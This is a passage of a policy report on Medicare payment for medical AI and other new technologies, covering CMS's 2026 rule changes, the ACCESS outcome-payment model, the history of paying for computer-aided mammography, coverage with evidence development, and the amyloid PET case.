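CMS has abolished the alternative route. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the rule took effect on 1 October 2026, but the change starts with applications for fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. From then on, every applicant must show substantial clinical improvement. CMS explained that the alternative route had allowed only a limited evaluation of each technology. It also ended the equivalent route for device pass-through, a temporary extra payment for new devices in outpatient clinics.

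This is the clearest case in 2026 of Medicare asking for more evidence before it pays. AI analyses in the outpatient new technology groups still don't have to meet the same test, so a company with thin evidence may concentrate on outpatient uses of its software, where Medicare pays the hospital a fee each time.

### Payment for outcomes

CMS began testing outcome payments in July 2026 with ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). PHTI describes it as a ten-year programme with more than 150 participating organisations, which manage chronic heart and metabolic conditions, muscle and joint problems, and behavioural health conditions. CMS pays half of the fee upfront and withholds the rest until it knows the patients' results. The rates are low enough to encourage automation, though participants don't have to use AI. The FDA runs a linked pilot for devices used in the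 programme.

Withholding half of the fee affects a company that relies on software differently from one that relies on staff. The table uses an invented fee of $300 per patient per year for 1,000 patients, and assumes that CMS pays the withheld half in full or not at all.

| Organisation | Cost of care | Result if patients miss the targets | Result if patients reach the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
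| Mostly staff, $200 per patient | $200,000 | –$50,000 | $100,000 |
| Mostly software, $50 per patient | $50,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Good results are worth $150,000 to either organisation. But the organisation that relies on software makes money even if nobody's blood pressure falls, because the upfront payment exceeds its costs. It would gain from enrolling as many people as possible unless CMS removed it for poor results or withheld more of the payment. Withholding part of the payment protects against a cheap, ineffective service only if the upfront part is less than the cost of providing the service.

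The targets also need a fair comparison. People often join a blood pressure programme when their readings are unusually high, and some of those readings would fall without treatment. If CMS rewarded any fall from the starting level, it would pay for some improvements the programme did not cause. PHTI's workshop participants wanted payers to compare results with what the health system would have achieved without AI. A payer could estimate those results from similar patients outside the programme.

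Even a sound result would apply to the whole service, including its staff, drugs and software. CMS could learn that one company's patients had better-controlled blood pressure than another's without learning whether the AI was responsible. That might be enough to decide whom to pay, but it would be of limited help to a hospital choosing software or a regulator looking for a fault in it.

Paying for outcomes is harder with diagnostic tests. PHTI says the outcome has to be measurable, validated and directly attributable to the intervention. Blood pressure meets these conditions fairly well because a clinic can measure it within weeks and knows how to treat it. A plaque analysis might prevent a heart attack ten years later, but only if the doctor prescribes a drug, the patient takes it and the drug works. Few hospitals would wait that long for half their fee. The payer could use an earlier measure,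 such as a change in treatment, but hospitals could then increase their income by changing treatment more often.

ACCESS also keeps out much of the existing health system. An organisation that joins can't receive other Medicare payments for the patients it enrols, so a clinic that treats the same people for other conditions would lose that income. PHTI therefore expects new companies to adopt AI through the programme faster than traditional clinics. Private insurers may widen the programme's reach, as plans that together insure 165 million Americans have pledged to use a similar structure by 2028.

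### CMS's roadmap and the "better than today" standard

In November 2026, CMS published an eight-page roadmap for clinical AI. Bettelheim reports that it proposes outcome payments for AI used in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. The administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care and work with states on new Medicaid payment methods. It would start with lower-risk uses and allow the software more autonomy if the evidence supported it, without requiring anyone to adopt AI.

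The roadmap calls for AI to be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness. It acknowledges the risks of false output, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy and security, but argues for weighing them against the delays, uneven quality and avoidable errors of current care. This comparison is reasonable for many uses. An AI eye examination that misses some disease can still help people who would otherwise go without one.

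The standard doesn't specify which provider's care counts as today's care. A program might do better than an overworked clinic with a long waiting list but worse than a specialist centre. If both adopted it, patients would gain at the clinic and lose at the centre, and a national average could hide the loss. The test for the inpatient add-on is stricter in this respect because it compares a technology with the care already available, even if many patients don't get that care.

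To apply the standard, CMS would need to know how patients fare now and after the software arrives, but it may not want to collect much data. Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks* quotes a federal official at an industry event who said that the government did not want to create "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting". She wanted only the reporting necessary to show that the technology works, causes no harm and improves on today's care. But harm to a small group of patients may appear only in detailed records, so showing that the technology causes no harm could require considerable reporting.

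The roadmap sets a direction but does not change any prices. Until CMS writes the roadmap's ideas into payment rules, hospitals will keep claiming fees and add-ons for AI under the existing methods.

### Other ways to pay

Ravi Parikh and Lorens Helmchen proposed several alternatives to a fee per use in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022). Payers could make no separate payment, so that hospitals buy only AI that pays for itself, or they could pay for outcomes instead of volume. Parikh and Helmchen also suggested rewarding makers for reducing bias and for software that works with different hospitals' systems.

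A payer could also make an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product at a set price if a company develops one that meets a stated standard. For example, it could commit to buying breast screening software that lets one radiologist read most mammograms without raising the rate of interval cancers. The company would know what evidence it needed before it began its trials. But the payer would have to choose the right standard years in advance, and might have to honor the promise after a cheaper method had appeared.

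Parikh and Helmchen also proposed time-limited payment, in which a payer pays separately for a new AI tool for a fixed period. Medicare's written coverage of plaque analysis has no expiry date, a weakness that time-limited payment could address. If payment ended on a known date, the maker would have to present evidence to keep it.

Time-limited payment would work as a check on medical AI only if renewal depended on evidence that the payer had specified at the start. Medicare's inpatient add-on already ends after about three years, but it ends because the ordinary rates should by then reflect the technology's cost. A program loses the add-on whether or not it is effective, and hospitals can keep using it either way.

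The payment period would also have to suit the question being studied. A three-year payment that began when the MASAI trial enrolled its first patient would have ended before the final results, although a payer could have extended it based on the interim results.

PHTI's workshop participants suggested prices that start high enough to encourage adoption, then fall as use grows, running costs drop and evidence accumulates. If Medicare paid $950.50 for each of the first 100,000 plaque analyses in a year and $100 for each one after that, the second 100,000 would cost $10 million instead of $95 million. Hospitals would still have some reason to offer the analysis, but much less reason to run it on everyone. However, the lower price might not cover the costs of a small hospital that started late.

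### Whether prices depend on evidence of benefit

Evidence can affect whether Medicare pays for a tool and how much it pays. From fiscal year 2028, an inpatient technology will need evidence of clinical improvement to qualify for an add-on payment. The amount will still depend on costs, so software that saves many lives will earn no more than equally expensive software that barely meets that requirement.

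Outpatient prices depend on benefit even less. Medicare pays $950.50 for a plaque analysis by any company whose software fits the code, whatever that company's studies found. If a large trial showed that the analysis did not prevent heart attacks, the rate would stay the same until CMS changed it, although the contractors could stop covering the service. Medicare had two prices for LumineticsCore in 2024, depending on where the patient was tested. Of these methods, only ACCESS bases part of the payment on patients' results.

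A benefit-based price would have to start from what the software changes. The study of HeartFlow's blood-flow analysis in English hospitals found about 143 analyses, 11 fewer patients having an angiogram and 22 fewer non-invasive tests per 1,000 patients scanned. If an angiogram costs $3,000 and each of the other tests $1,000, the savings would be roughly $55,000, or about $385 per analysis, assuming the software caused the whole drop. A payer would need evidence of better health to justify paying more than that, and the study found no fall in deaths.

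The same calculation isn't possible for plaque analysis, because DECODE did not measure what the new treatment plans cost or whether they prevented heart attacks. A payer would need follow-up data on patients who had the analysis and on similar patients who did not. Hospitals have little reason to collect such data while they receive the full fee without it.

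## Computer-aided mammography: payment before proof

Medicare began paying extra for computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography in 2001, two decades before it paid separately for plaque analysis. CAD software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. By 2012 American clinics were using it on most screening mammograms, although the largest studies of ordinary practice had found no clear benefit to women. Medicare stopped paying the separate fee at the end of 2016.

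### What the FDA approved

The first product was ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology of California. Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* describes how it worked. A laser scanner digitized the film, and a program marked suspicious areas on a screen. The radiologist, who had already read the film, then went back to those areas and decided whether any needed follow-up. The system used neural networks, a form of AI, to tell lesions from normal tissue and listed at $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998).

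The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998) dates the approval of R2's software to 26 June 1998. Premarket approval was the strictest route to market. The supporting studies suggested that radiologists would find almost 88 of every 100 cancers with the software, up from about 80 without it. R2 reasoned that radiologists missed as many as 15% of breast cancers and that its software could detect up to 85% of those.

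Much of this early evidence came from collections of mammograms that researchers had selected, in which cancers are far more common than in ordinary screening. This matters because, as Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) explained in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, radiologists without CAD find four or five cancers per 1,000 women. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would add one more, and to find it the radiologist would have to pick out one correct mark and dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false ones.

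Some radiologists had doubts from the start. Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

In February 1999 the FDA approved the protocol for a post-approval study of ImageChecker, according to beudamed's *P970058 S003*, a copy of the agency's record. Three years later, when Medicare was already paying for the software, the FDA approved a more modest claim for it. The old claim was that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could lead to early detection of another 30,500. The new one, in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, was earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, and only in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

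### How Medicare came to pay

Congress, which has long set Medicare's screening benefits by law, itself decided that Medicare would pay for CAD. Health Imaging's *AIM* reports on a 2010 study of that decision by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues. Manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied for it. Members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny women an advance in cancer screening. Congress had also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no body of its own to review the medical evidence.

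Congress passed the provision in the final hours of its term in late 2000, as part of a larger spending bill, as AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography* noted. It added $15 to the payment when a clinic converted a film mammogram to a digital image and analysed it with software.

In *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), the Health Care Financing Administration, now CMS, told its contractors how to apply the law. From 1 April 2001, the payment ceiling for a screening mammogram on film rose from $69.23 to $84.23 if the clinic used CAD. Clinics needed the usual federal certification for mammography. The instruction included no accuracy standard for the software and no requirement that clinics report what happened to the women.

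In the same year, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, recommended instead that coverage of new screening technologies depend on evidence of improved clinical outcome, according to Cancer Network's *film mammography still gold standard iom report*.

In 2002, CAD got its own billing code, which clinics added to the code for the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003) gave the 2002 Medicare rate as $17.14, but the two components it listed add up to $17.74, which also fits the reported 7.8% rise to $19.13 in 2003. Of the new rate, $15.82 was for equipment and other technical costs and $3.31 was for the radiologist's extra work. At $15.82 each, a clinic would recover ImageChecker's 1998 list price after about 11,350 Medicare mammograms, ignoring running costs.

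Use rose quickly. The figures below come from Health Imaging, NEJM Journal Watch and Lehman and colleagues, and cover somewhat different groups of women.

| Year | Share of screening mammograms read with CAD | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4.8% | Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 |
| 2003 | 26.9% | Medicare patients aged 68 to 89 |
| 2006 | 60.5% | Medicare patients aged 67 to 89 |
| 2008 | 74% | Medicare patients |
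| 2012 | 83% | Women of all ages in a group of research registries |

Payment probably explains much of CAD's spread, since few clinics had bought the software in the three years between the FDA's approval and the first insurance payments. But clinics were also replacing film with digital machines in this period, which made CAD easier to install.

### Two studies of ordinary practice

In April 2007, Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in American community practice. They followed 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State, and checked registries for cancers diagnosed within a year. Seven of the facilities introduced ImageChecker during the study.

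According to NIH's summary, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), the seven facilities recalled 32% more women for further tests and performed 20% more biopsies after adopting CAD, but the number of cancers they found hardly changed. Fenton and colleagues estimated that for each additional cancer found with CAD, clinics would recall 156 women who did not have cancer and perform 14 unnecessary biopsies. The additional cancer might also be ductal carcinoma in situ, one of the least dangerous kind, which is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. Its share of the cancers found rose from 28% to 37%.

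The study provided much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed cancers. Only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD belonged to women who turned out to have cancer, so the study could have failed to detect a real improvement in sensitivity. Fenton and colleagues calculated that settling that question would require about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

Other researchers disagreed. In 2008, Gromet's group compared readings by one radiologist, one radiologist with CAD and two radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that CAD helped the single reader find more cancers, with only a small increase in recalls. American payers needed to know whether CAD improved on one radiologist alone. The one large randomised trial, in Europe, did not answer that question because it compared one radiologist using CAD with two working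 without it.

The study by Lehman and colleagues was nearly as large as Fenton's group had called for. It covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women, read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used CAD for 495,818 of the mammograms.

| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
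| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Recalls per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |

Neither study showed that CAD clearly helped radiologists find more cancers, but only the first found more false alarms. Radiologists may have learned to ignore CAD's marks by the time of the second study, which would explain why both the harm and any benefit were so small. But Lehman and colleagues' results did not change when they excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, so any such learning must have happened early or before their study began.

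A smaller comparison in the second study is more worrying. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Earlier research had found that radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. But Lehman and colleagues urged caution about this subgroup analysis. Neither study assigned women at random, and radiologists may have used CAD on the more difficult mammograms.

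### What it cost and how the fee ended

Medicare paid about $19.5 million for CAD in 2003. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues estimated that if every American facility adopted CAD, the annual cost of screening, including follow-up tests, would rise by $550 million, or 18%. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues put CAD fees alone at over $400 million a year. Medicare's rate had fallen to about $7 by then, but many private insurers were paying more than $20.

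The $400 million is plausible. Lehman and colleagues cite an FDA estimate of 38.8 million mammograms a year. If 80% were for screening and clinics used CAD on 83% of those, they used it about 26 million times a year, and $400 million averages roughly $15.50 per use.

At least one private insurer, ODS Companies of Portland, Oregon, announced that it would stop paying for CAD because of the 2007 study, then reversed the decision after reviewing the literature, according to AuntMinnie's *Oregon CAD flare-up subsides, but questions remain*. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a 2011 study by Fenton's group in which CAD again increased recalls without improving sensitivity. The Hospitalist published a summary of Fenton's commentary on the 2015 study under the heading *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*.

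A change in billing codes ended the separate fee. On 1 January 2017, the AMA deleted the add-on codes for CAD and introduced mammography codes that include it "when performed". Medicare made the same change to its own mammography codes that year and adopted the AMA's codes in 2018. Since then, a clinic has received one payment for the mammogram whether or not it uses the software.

This removed the reward for each use of CAD almost ten years after the first large negative study, but it did not end coverage. Coders routinely combine services that clinicians nearly always bill together, and they can do this without finding either service ineffective.

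### What Medicare could have done

Medicare was in a good position to find out whether CAD worked. In 2003 it spent $19.5 million on CAD at $19.13 per mammogram, enough for about a million mammograms, and it paid for more than twice as many without CAD. Fenton's group had said that 750,000 mammograms in total would be enough to study the question. The billing code identified the mammograms read with CAD, and cancer registries held the diagnoses. Outside researchers later linked the billing records to the registries, using public research money.

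Medicare could have paid the extra $15 only to clinics that reported their results to a registry, or introduced the fee in some regions before others. Either approach would probably have required a change in the law, because Congress itself had set the payment. The rules would also have had to specify what result would end the payment. Otherwise, Medicare might have collected the same evidence as Lehman and colleagues and kept paying.

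Such research is harder now, because a claim under the packaged payment doesn't show whether the clinic used CAD.

### Whether the case applies to newer AI

Makers of current AI can fairly reply that CAD's poor results are weak evidence about how accurate a product sold in 2026 will be. ImageChecker was much older software. Its neural networks were far simpler than today's, and radiologists had to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer. In the MASAI trial, Swedish clinics using newer software dropped most second readings without the rise in interval cancers that the trial was designed to rule out.

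They are better evidence about how far to trust tests done before a product goes on sale. The current FDA rule for CAD, reproduced in Innolitics' *M1000 IMAGECHECKER (P970058)*, requires the maker to show that the software improves radiologists' diagnostic accuracy, but not that women fare better. In 2020 the FDA moved this software out of its highest-risk class. The clinical testing of MammoScreen 4, a recent AI product, consisted of three studies of radiologists reading sets of cases, according to Innolitics. Such studies may predict performance in the clinic better than they did in 1998, but a payer can't assume so.

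Newer technology has not changed the payment incentive either. Parikh and Helmchen warned that a fee per use would encourage overuse of AI, drawing on experience with other imaging and procedures. CAD is a closer precedent, and if Lehman and colleagues are right that it had no established benefit, no fee for it was justified.

Software can change before a study of it is published, and newer products make this problem worse. R2 had updated its program by the time Fenton's study appeared, so a defender of CAD could say that the results applied to an outdated version. The FDA cleared MammoScreen 4 together with a plan for future changes, so a payer that waits for a study of the current version may wait indefinitely unless it decides beforehand which changes require new evidence.

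### Paying for AI mammograms in 2026

The codes introduced in 2017 also affect payment for newer AI. A clinic that uses AI to mark a screening mammogram bills the same code and receives the same fee as one that doesn't. CMS's Software as a Medical Service proposal would not change how Medicare pays for software it already packages.

A clinic can pay for the AI out of the mammogram fee, which makes sense if the software saves enough of the radiologist's time, or it can charge the patient. By early 2024 RadNet, a large chain of imaging centers, was offering women an optional AI reading for $40. That is more than twice what Medicare paid for CAD in 2003 and nearly six times what it paid in 2015.

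When women are charged directly, no insurer reviews the evidence, and each woman has to judge whether the reading is worth the money. The charge also makes the results harder to interpret. Women who pay may be wealthier than those who decline, or more worried because of a family history of breast cancer. If clinics find more cancers among the women who pay, part of the difference may come from who chose to pay.

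## Medicare's coverage in exchange for evidence

In 2005, four years after Medicare started paying for CAD in mammography, CMS began using coverage with evidence development (CED). Under CED, it pays for a service only if patients' data go into an approved study or registry. A registry is an ongoing database that records every patient who has a certain treatment or test and what happened to them.

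CMS uses coverage with evidence development (CED) for services that look promising but do not yet have the evidence to count as reasonable and necessary. A hospital that joins a CED study gets paid for the service, its patients receive it, and researchers can find out whether the service helped. Patients, hospitals and study sponsors can decline to take part, but Medicare then generally does not pay for the service.

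In *Coverage With Evidence Development*, Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022) trace the idea to earlier Medicare decisions on lung surgery in 1996 and implanted heart pumps in 2003. They suggest that CED may have rescued at least one product, Watchman, an implant meant to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Watchman missed the main target in its first trial, but the FDA approved it after further studies, and Medicare covered it under CED.

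### The legal basis and the dispute over it

CMS relies mainly on an awkwardly worded exception in the Medicare statute. The law bars payment for services in "research conducted pursuant to section 1142" if they are not reasonable and necessary for that research. Section 1142 directs the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, to conduct and support studies of which tests and treatments work. CMS reads this restriction as permission for Medicare to pay for a service that is reasonable and necessary for such a study, even if nobody has yet shown that patients need it.

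Some early decisions on coverage with evidence development (CED) rested on the ordinary "reasonable and necessary" test. According to AHRQ, CMS distinguished two kinds of CED in 2006. In the first, CMS wanted research on a service it had not yet accepted. In the second, it had accepted the service but wanted data that claims don't contain, to check that the right patients were getting it. CMS has since dropped the distinction, but monitoring an AI tool in routine use would be more like the second kind.

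*Facade of Evidence* (2023), a report attacking the programme, calls CED an "extralegal paradigm" and accuses CMS of focusing increasingly on prices, which the law does not let it consider when deciding coverage. CMS's reading of the statute does have a weak point, because manufacturers and professional societies can sponsor CED studies, and AHRQ may do no more than review and endorse them. It is debatable whether such studies count as research "conducted pursuant to" AHRQ's section of the law.

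The case law mostly favors CMS. In *Authority of Medicare to Limit Coverage of FDA-Approved Products*, Daval and Kesselheim (2023) found that courts had repeatedly upheld the agency's discretion to cover a product more narrowly than the FDA approved it. They still thought Congress might want to reaffirm that power in the statute.

Critics also object to CED's effect on patients. USC Schaeffer Center's *Medicare's 'Coverage With Evidence Development'* (2023) argued that CMS should abandon CED, or at least limit it to uses the FDA has not approved, because it prevents wider access to new treatments. The Alliance for Aging Research, a patient group, made a similar complaint about CMS's revised rules in its *Statement on Restrictive Medicare Coverage Policies* (2024). By contrast, Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues warned in *Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era* (2025) that abolishing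 CED would take away one of CMS's main tools. They preferred faster processes, more flexible studies and better data systems.

Much of this disagreement is about what Medicare would do without CED. CMS compares CED with no coverage, so it sees the programme as widening access, while the critics compare it with full coverage of whatever the FDA has approved. Many AI tools fit neither comparison, because Medicare already pays for them under a billing code without a written coverage decision.

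### Getting a study approved

CMS can apply CED only through a national coverage determination. When it proposes a decision, it normally publishes details of the study it wants so the public can comment on them. After the final decision, a sponsor submits a full protocol. CMS checks that the study would answer the agency's question, AHRQ reviews the protocol against the scientific standards, and CMS lists approved studies on its website. Hospitals can then join an approved study and bill Medicare for the service.

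The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no explicit time frame for approving a CED study or for reviewing the findings. Its report, *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025), describes the whole coverage process.

CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024) is the current guidance. It gives 17 standards for an acceptable study:

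| Subject | What CMS expects |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | The skills and resources to finish the study |
| Milestones | A written schedule for starting, enrolling patients and reporting interim and final results |
| Protocol | Public registration, and a full protocol and analysis plan before the study starts |
| Context | Results that should fill the gap CMS identified |
| Design | Valid evidence about health, with little bias, and a justification if there is no comparison group |
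| Population | Patients who resemble those on Medicare who would get the service |
| Subgroups | A plan for enrolling and analysing groups that trials often miss |
| Care setting | Data from the places where patients would normally get the service, where feasible |
| Outcomes | Results that matter to patients, or a stand-in that reliably predicts them |
| Success criteria | A threshold for the main outcome, set in consultation with CMS and AHRQ |
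| Data quality | Complete and accurate data, enough patients and long enough follow-up |
| Validity | Reasons to think the data measure what the researchers say they measure |
| Sensitivity analyses | Planned checks on whether the result depends on the analysts' choices |
| Reporting | Final results to CMS, and published or submitted for publication, within 12 months of the study's primary completion date |
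| Sharing | Data, methods and code for CMS or a third party it approves |
| Governance | Rules for privacy, data security and consent |
| Legal | More than a study of toxicity or disease processes in healthy people |

Most of the evidence behind AI tools falls short of these standards. A trial that measured only a program's accuracy would normally fail the outcomes standard, unless its sponsor could show that accuracy reliably predicts better health. Medicare set no equivalent of the success threshold when it paid for CAD. None of the 17 standards covers software that changes during the study.

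CMS asks for a study design that can credibly answer the question. A careful comparison of patients in ordinary care may be enough, so a randomised trial isn't always required. But CMS warns that isolating a treatment's effect is often impossible without a suitable comparison group.

### What hospitals have to submit

A hospital's paperwork depends on the study. Hospitals that replace aortic valves through a blood vessel send patient data to a national registry. For a spinal procedure and a type of pacemaker, CMS allowed studies that use only the claims hospitals already submit. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* web page also links to instructions for putting clinical trial numbers on claims, which helps connect a payment to a study.

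Registries can burden hospitals heavily. Hospitals that implanted defibrillators to prevent sudden cardiac death had to report to one for more than 12 years. Zeitler and colleagues write that data collection never became part of the clinical routine, and that its cost gave hospitals a strong reason to leave once CMS dropped the requirement in 2018. A payer that wants to monitor an AI tool indefinitely would face the same problem, because hospitals have much less reason to keep reporting when their payment no longer depends on it.

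### How the condition ends

CMS lifts the condition by reopening the national determination, as it would any other. In its 2024 guidance, the agency said CED should not last indefinitely and that it planned to re-examine the evidence on a date tied to a study's completion. It also encouraged sponsors to report interim results so that coverage could change quickly afterward.

That plan sets no firm expiry date, and a study that never finishes may never trigger the review. The guidance also does not bind CMS. CMS considers a CED cycle complete when it removes the requirement to take part in a study. CMS says much less about what should happen if the study shows the service doesn't work.

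Staffing also affects what CMS can review, and a shortage will make it easier for the agency to start paying for something than to stop. Officials told GAO that they put requests to improve access ahead of requests to remove coverage. The group that runs national determinations had lost 22% of its staff since December 2024, and a hiring freeze had been in place since July 2023. About 350 national determinations were more than ten years old.

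### The record since 2005

Zeitler and colleagues counted 27 CED decisions between 2005 and 2022. Only four concerned diagnostic services, and the coverage conditions had lasted from 1 to 16 years.

By the time of the review, CMS had lifted the condition and kept national coverage in four cases, after 4 to 12 years: carotid artery stents, defibrillators for preventing sudden death, MRI scans for patients with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for chronic wounds. CMS itself counted three in 2024. The difference may come from definitions, since the USC Schaeffer Center also counted four but described only three as ending in broad national coverage.

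CMS also withdrew its national decisions on the artificial heart, after 13 years and six studies, and on home oxygen for cluster headaches, leaving coverage of both to its local contractors. It had agreed in 2011 to cover the oxygen within a study, but nobody set one up, so Medicare patients effectively had no coverage for ten years.

The remaining 21 conditions were still in force. At most 4 of the 27 decisions had therefore led to a settled national verdict, all of them favorable. CMS had never ended a CED cycle by refusing national coverage because of poor study results. It would be surprising if all 27 promising services worked, even if CMS chose its candidates well. A negative verdict is also less likely when studies stall or never start.

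CED has been better at producing research than at producing decisions. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 approved studies as of July 2023. Of these, 32 were complete, 14 had stopped early and 16 had an unknown status. Results were public for 57, and the studies had led to 556 papers. Clinical guidelines cited 44% of the papers from registries and 28% of those from trials. Janda and colleagues could not tell how many of the studies would have happened without CED.

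In 2024, CMS reported that 42 of more than 120 approved studies had generated evidence, covering 14 topics. By that count, roughly half of the services had been available to some patients for years without adding to the evidence CMS wanted.

Medicare still uses coverage with evidence development (CED). Under a decision that took effect in July 2025, it pays for one type of repair to the heart's tricuspid valve only under CED, according to Aetna's *Medicare coverage determinations*.

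### Amyloid PET: the question

CMS had the same doubt about amyloid PET, a type of brain scan, that payers often have about AI tests. The scan could detect amyloid, but nobody had shown that detecting it improved patients' health.

The scan detects amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Before the scan, the patient receives a radioactive tracer that makes the plaques visible. A negative result makes Alzheimer's unlikely, but a positive result does not prove that a patient has it, because some older people with normal memory also have plaques.

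In September 2013, CMS decided that the beta amyloid PET scan did not meet the ordinary coverage standard. It agreed to pay for one scan per patient within approved studies, either to rule out Alzheimer's when doctors could not easily tell it from another dementia or to help choose patients for trials of new treatments. CMS's *Beta Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography in Dementia and Neurodegenerative Disease* (2023), the proposal that later ended the arrangement, repeats CMS's test for diagnostic imaging, which is whether using the scan to guide care improves health.

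CMS approved four studies. Two were small trials of exercise and of computerised memory training, which used the scan but did not test whether having it helped anyone. Only the other two, IDEAS (Imaging Dementia—Evidence for Amyloid Scanning) and its successor, New IDEAS, addressed the question about patients' care. The American College of Radiology (ACR) sponsored both.

### What IDEAS found

CMS approved IDEAS in March 2015, nearly 18 months after the coverage decision. Dementia specialists could enrol Medicare patients aged 65 or over who had dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a less severe loss of memory or thinking ability. The cause had to remain uncertain after a full examination, and the specialist had to expect the scan to affect the patient's diagnosis and care.

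*Racial and Ethnic Differences in Amyloid PET Positivity* (Wilkins, Windon and colleagues, 2022) reports that 21,949 patients enrolled. The study involved 946 specialists at 595 practices, and 343 imaging centres. Of those enrolled, 3,337 never had the scan, and 18,256 had a usable positive or negative result.

The main analysis compared each patient's care before the scan with care about 90 days later. NeurologyLive (2023) gives the results for 11,409 patients:

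| Patients | Number | Care changed after the scan | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cognitive impairment | 6,905 | 4,159 (60.2%) | 30% |
| Dementia | 4,504 | 2,859 (63.5%) | 30% |

Doctors also changed the diagnosis from Alzheimer's to something else in 25.1% of patients, and from something else to Alzheimer's in 10.5%.

The results easily passed the target, but the study had no comparison group. Some patients would have had their drugs changed within three months without a scan, particularly as they were seeing a specialist about an unexplained problem. The enrolment rules also selected patients whose doctors already expected the result to matter. A change in care could also be fairly modest. *Amyloid PET and changes in clinical management*, a report on New IDEAS, describes that study's measure as a change in Alzheimer's drugs, other drugs, or counselling about safety and future planning.

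Like DECODE, the much smaller study of AI plaque analysis, IDEAS shows that doctors act on a test result but does not show that patients benefit. The IDEAS researchers concluded that further research was needed to determine whether the scan was associated with better outcomes.

The IDEAS researchers had planned to look at patients' health. *Association of residential neighborhood disadvantage with amyloid PET positivity*, a later analysis of the same patients, describes health over 12 months as one of the study's topics. Yet CMS's 2023 review of the evidence contains no IDEAS result on hospital admissions or any other measure of health. It lists two papers from the study, one on changes in care and one on racial differences in scan results.

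IDEAS also enrolled few patients from some of the groups most affected by Alzheimer's. Black Americans are about twice as likely as white Americans to have the disease, but they made up only 3% of the patients with mild cognitive impairment and 5% of those with dementia. In New IDEAS, which CMS approved in April 2020, 938 of the 4,363 participants (21.5%) were Black. By July 2023, however, CMS described New IDEAS as inactive because of enrolment problems.

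### Why CMS removed the condition

The IDEAS results appeared in April 2019, but CMS did not reopen its decision until June 2022. Feedback during a separate review of new Alzheimer's drugs that remove amyloid from the brain prompted CMS to do so. At first CMS asked only whether to allow more than one scan per patient. Most of the 36 public comments called for a wider review, and many of these supported ending CED. A few opposed any coverage because nobody had established that the scan was useful.

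The drugs gave doctors a new, practical reason to scan for amyloid before prescribing, and possibly to scan again to decide when to stop. In a trial of lecanemab in 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on a dementia scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points on placebo. The researchers had confirmed by PET or spinal fluid testing that every participant had amyloid. An earlier drug, solanezumab, had failed in trials where roughly a quarter of participants turned out to have no amyloid on their scans.

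CMS gave this as its main reason for ending CED. It said that relevant research had taken place outside the programme, that separate studies of the scan were no longer needed, and that it expected no more proposals. On 13 October 2023 it removed the national determination and left coverage to its local contractors, who could pay for more than one scan per patient.

The outcome therefore depended more on other events than on the evidence from CED. IDEAS had shown that the scan affected care, but CMS did not give that as the reason for its decision, and the scan's effect on patients' health remained unsettled. CMS also did not declare the scan reasonable and necessary nationwide. If the drug trials had failed, the condition might still be in force.

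The ten years brought some benefit. The two IDEAS studies gave about 20,000 Medicare patients access to the scan, ACR (2023) reports, and doctors learned how often the result changes a diagnosis. But the case shows that a test's value can depend on the treatment available. Laser surgery was available from the start of screening for diabetic eye disease, whereas amyloid PET spent most of its time under CED without an equivalent treatment. A better-designed study might therefore have found no benefit in 2018 and a real one in 2023.

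### Faster routes for breakthrough devices

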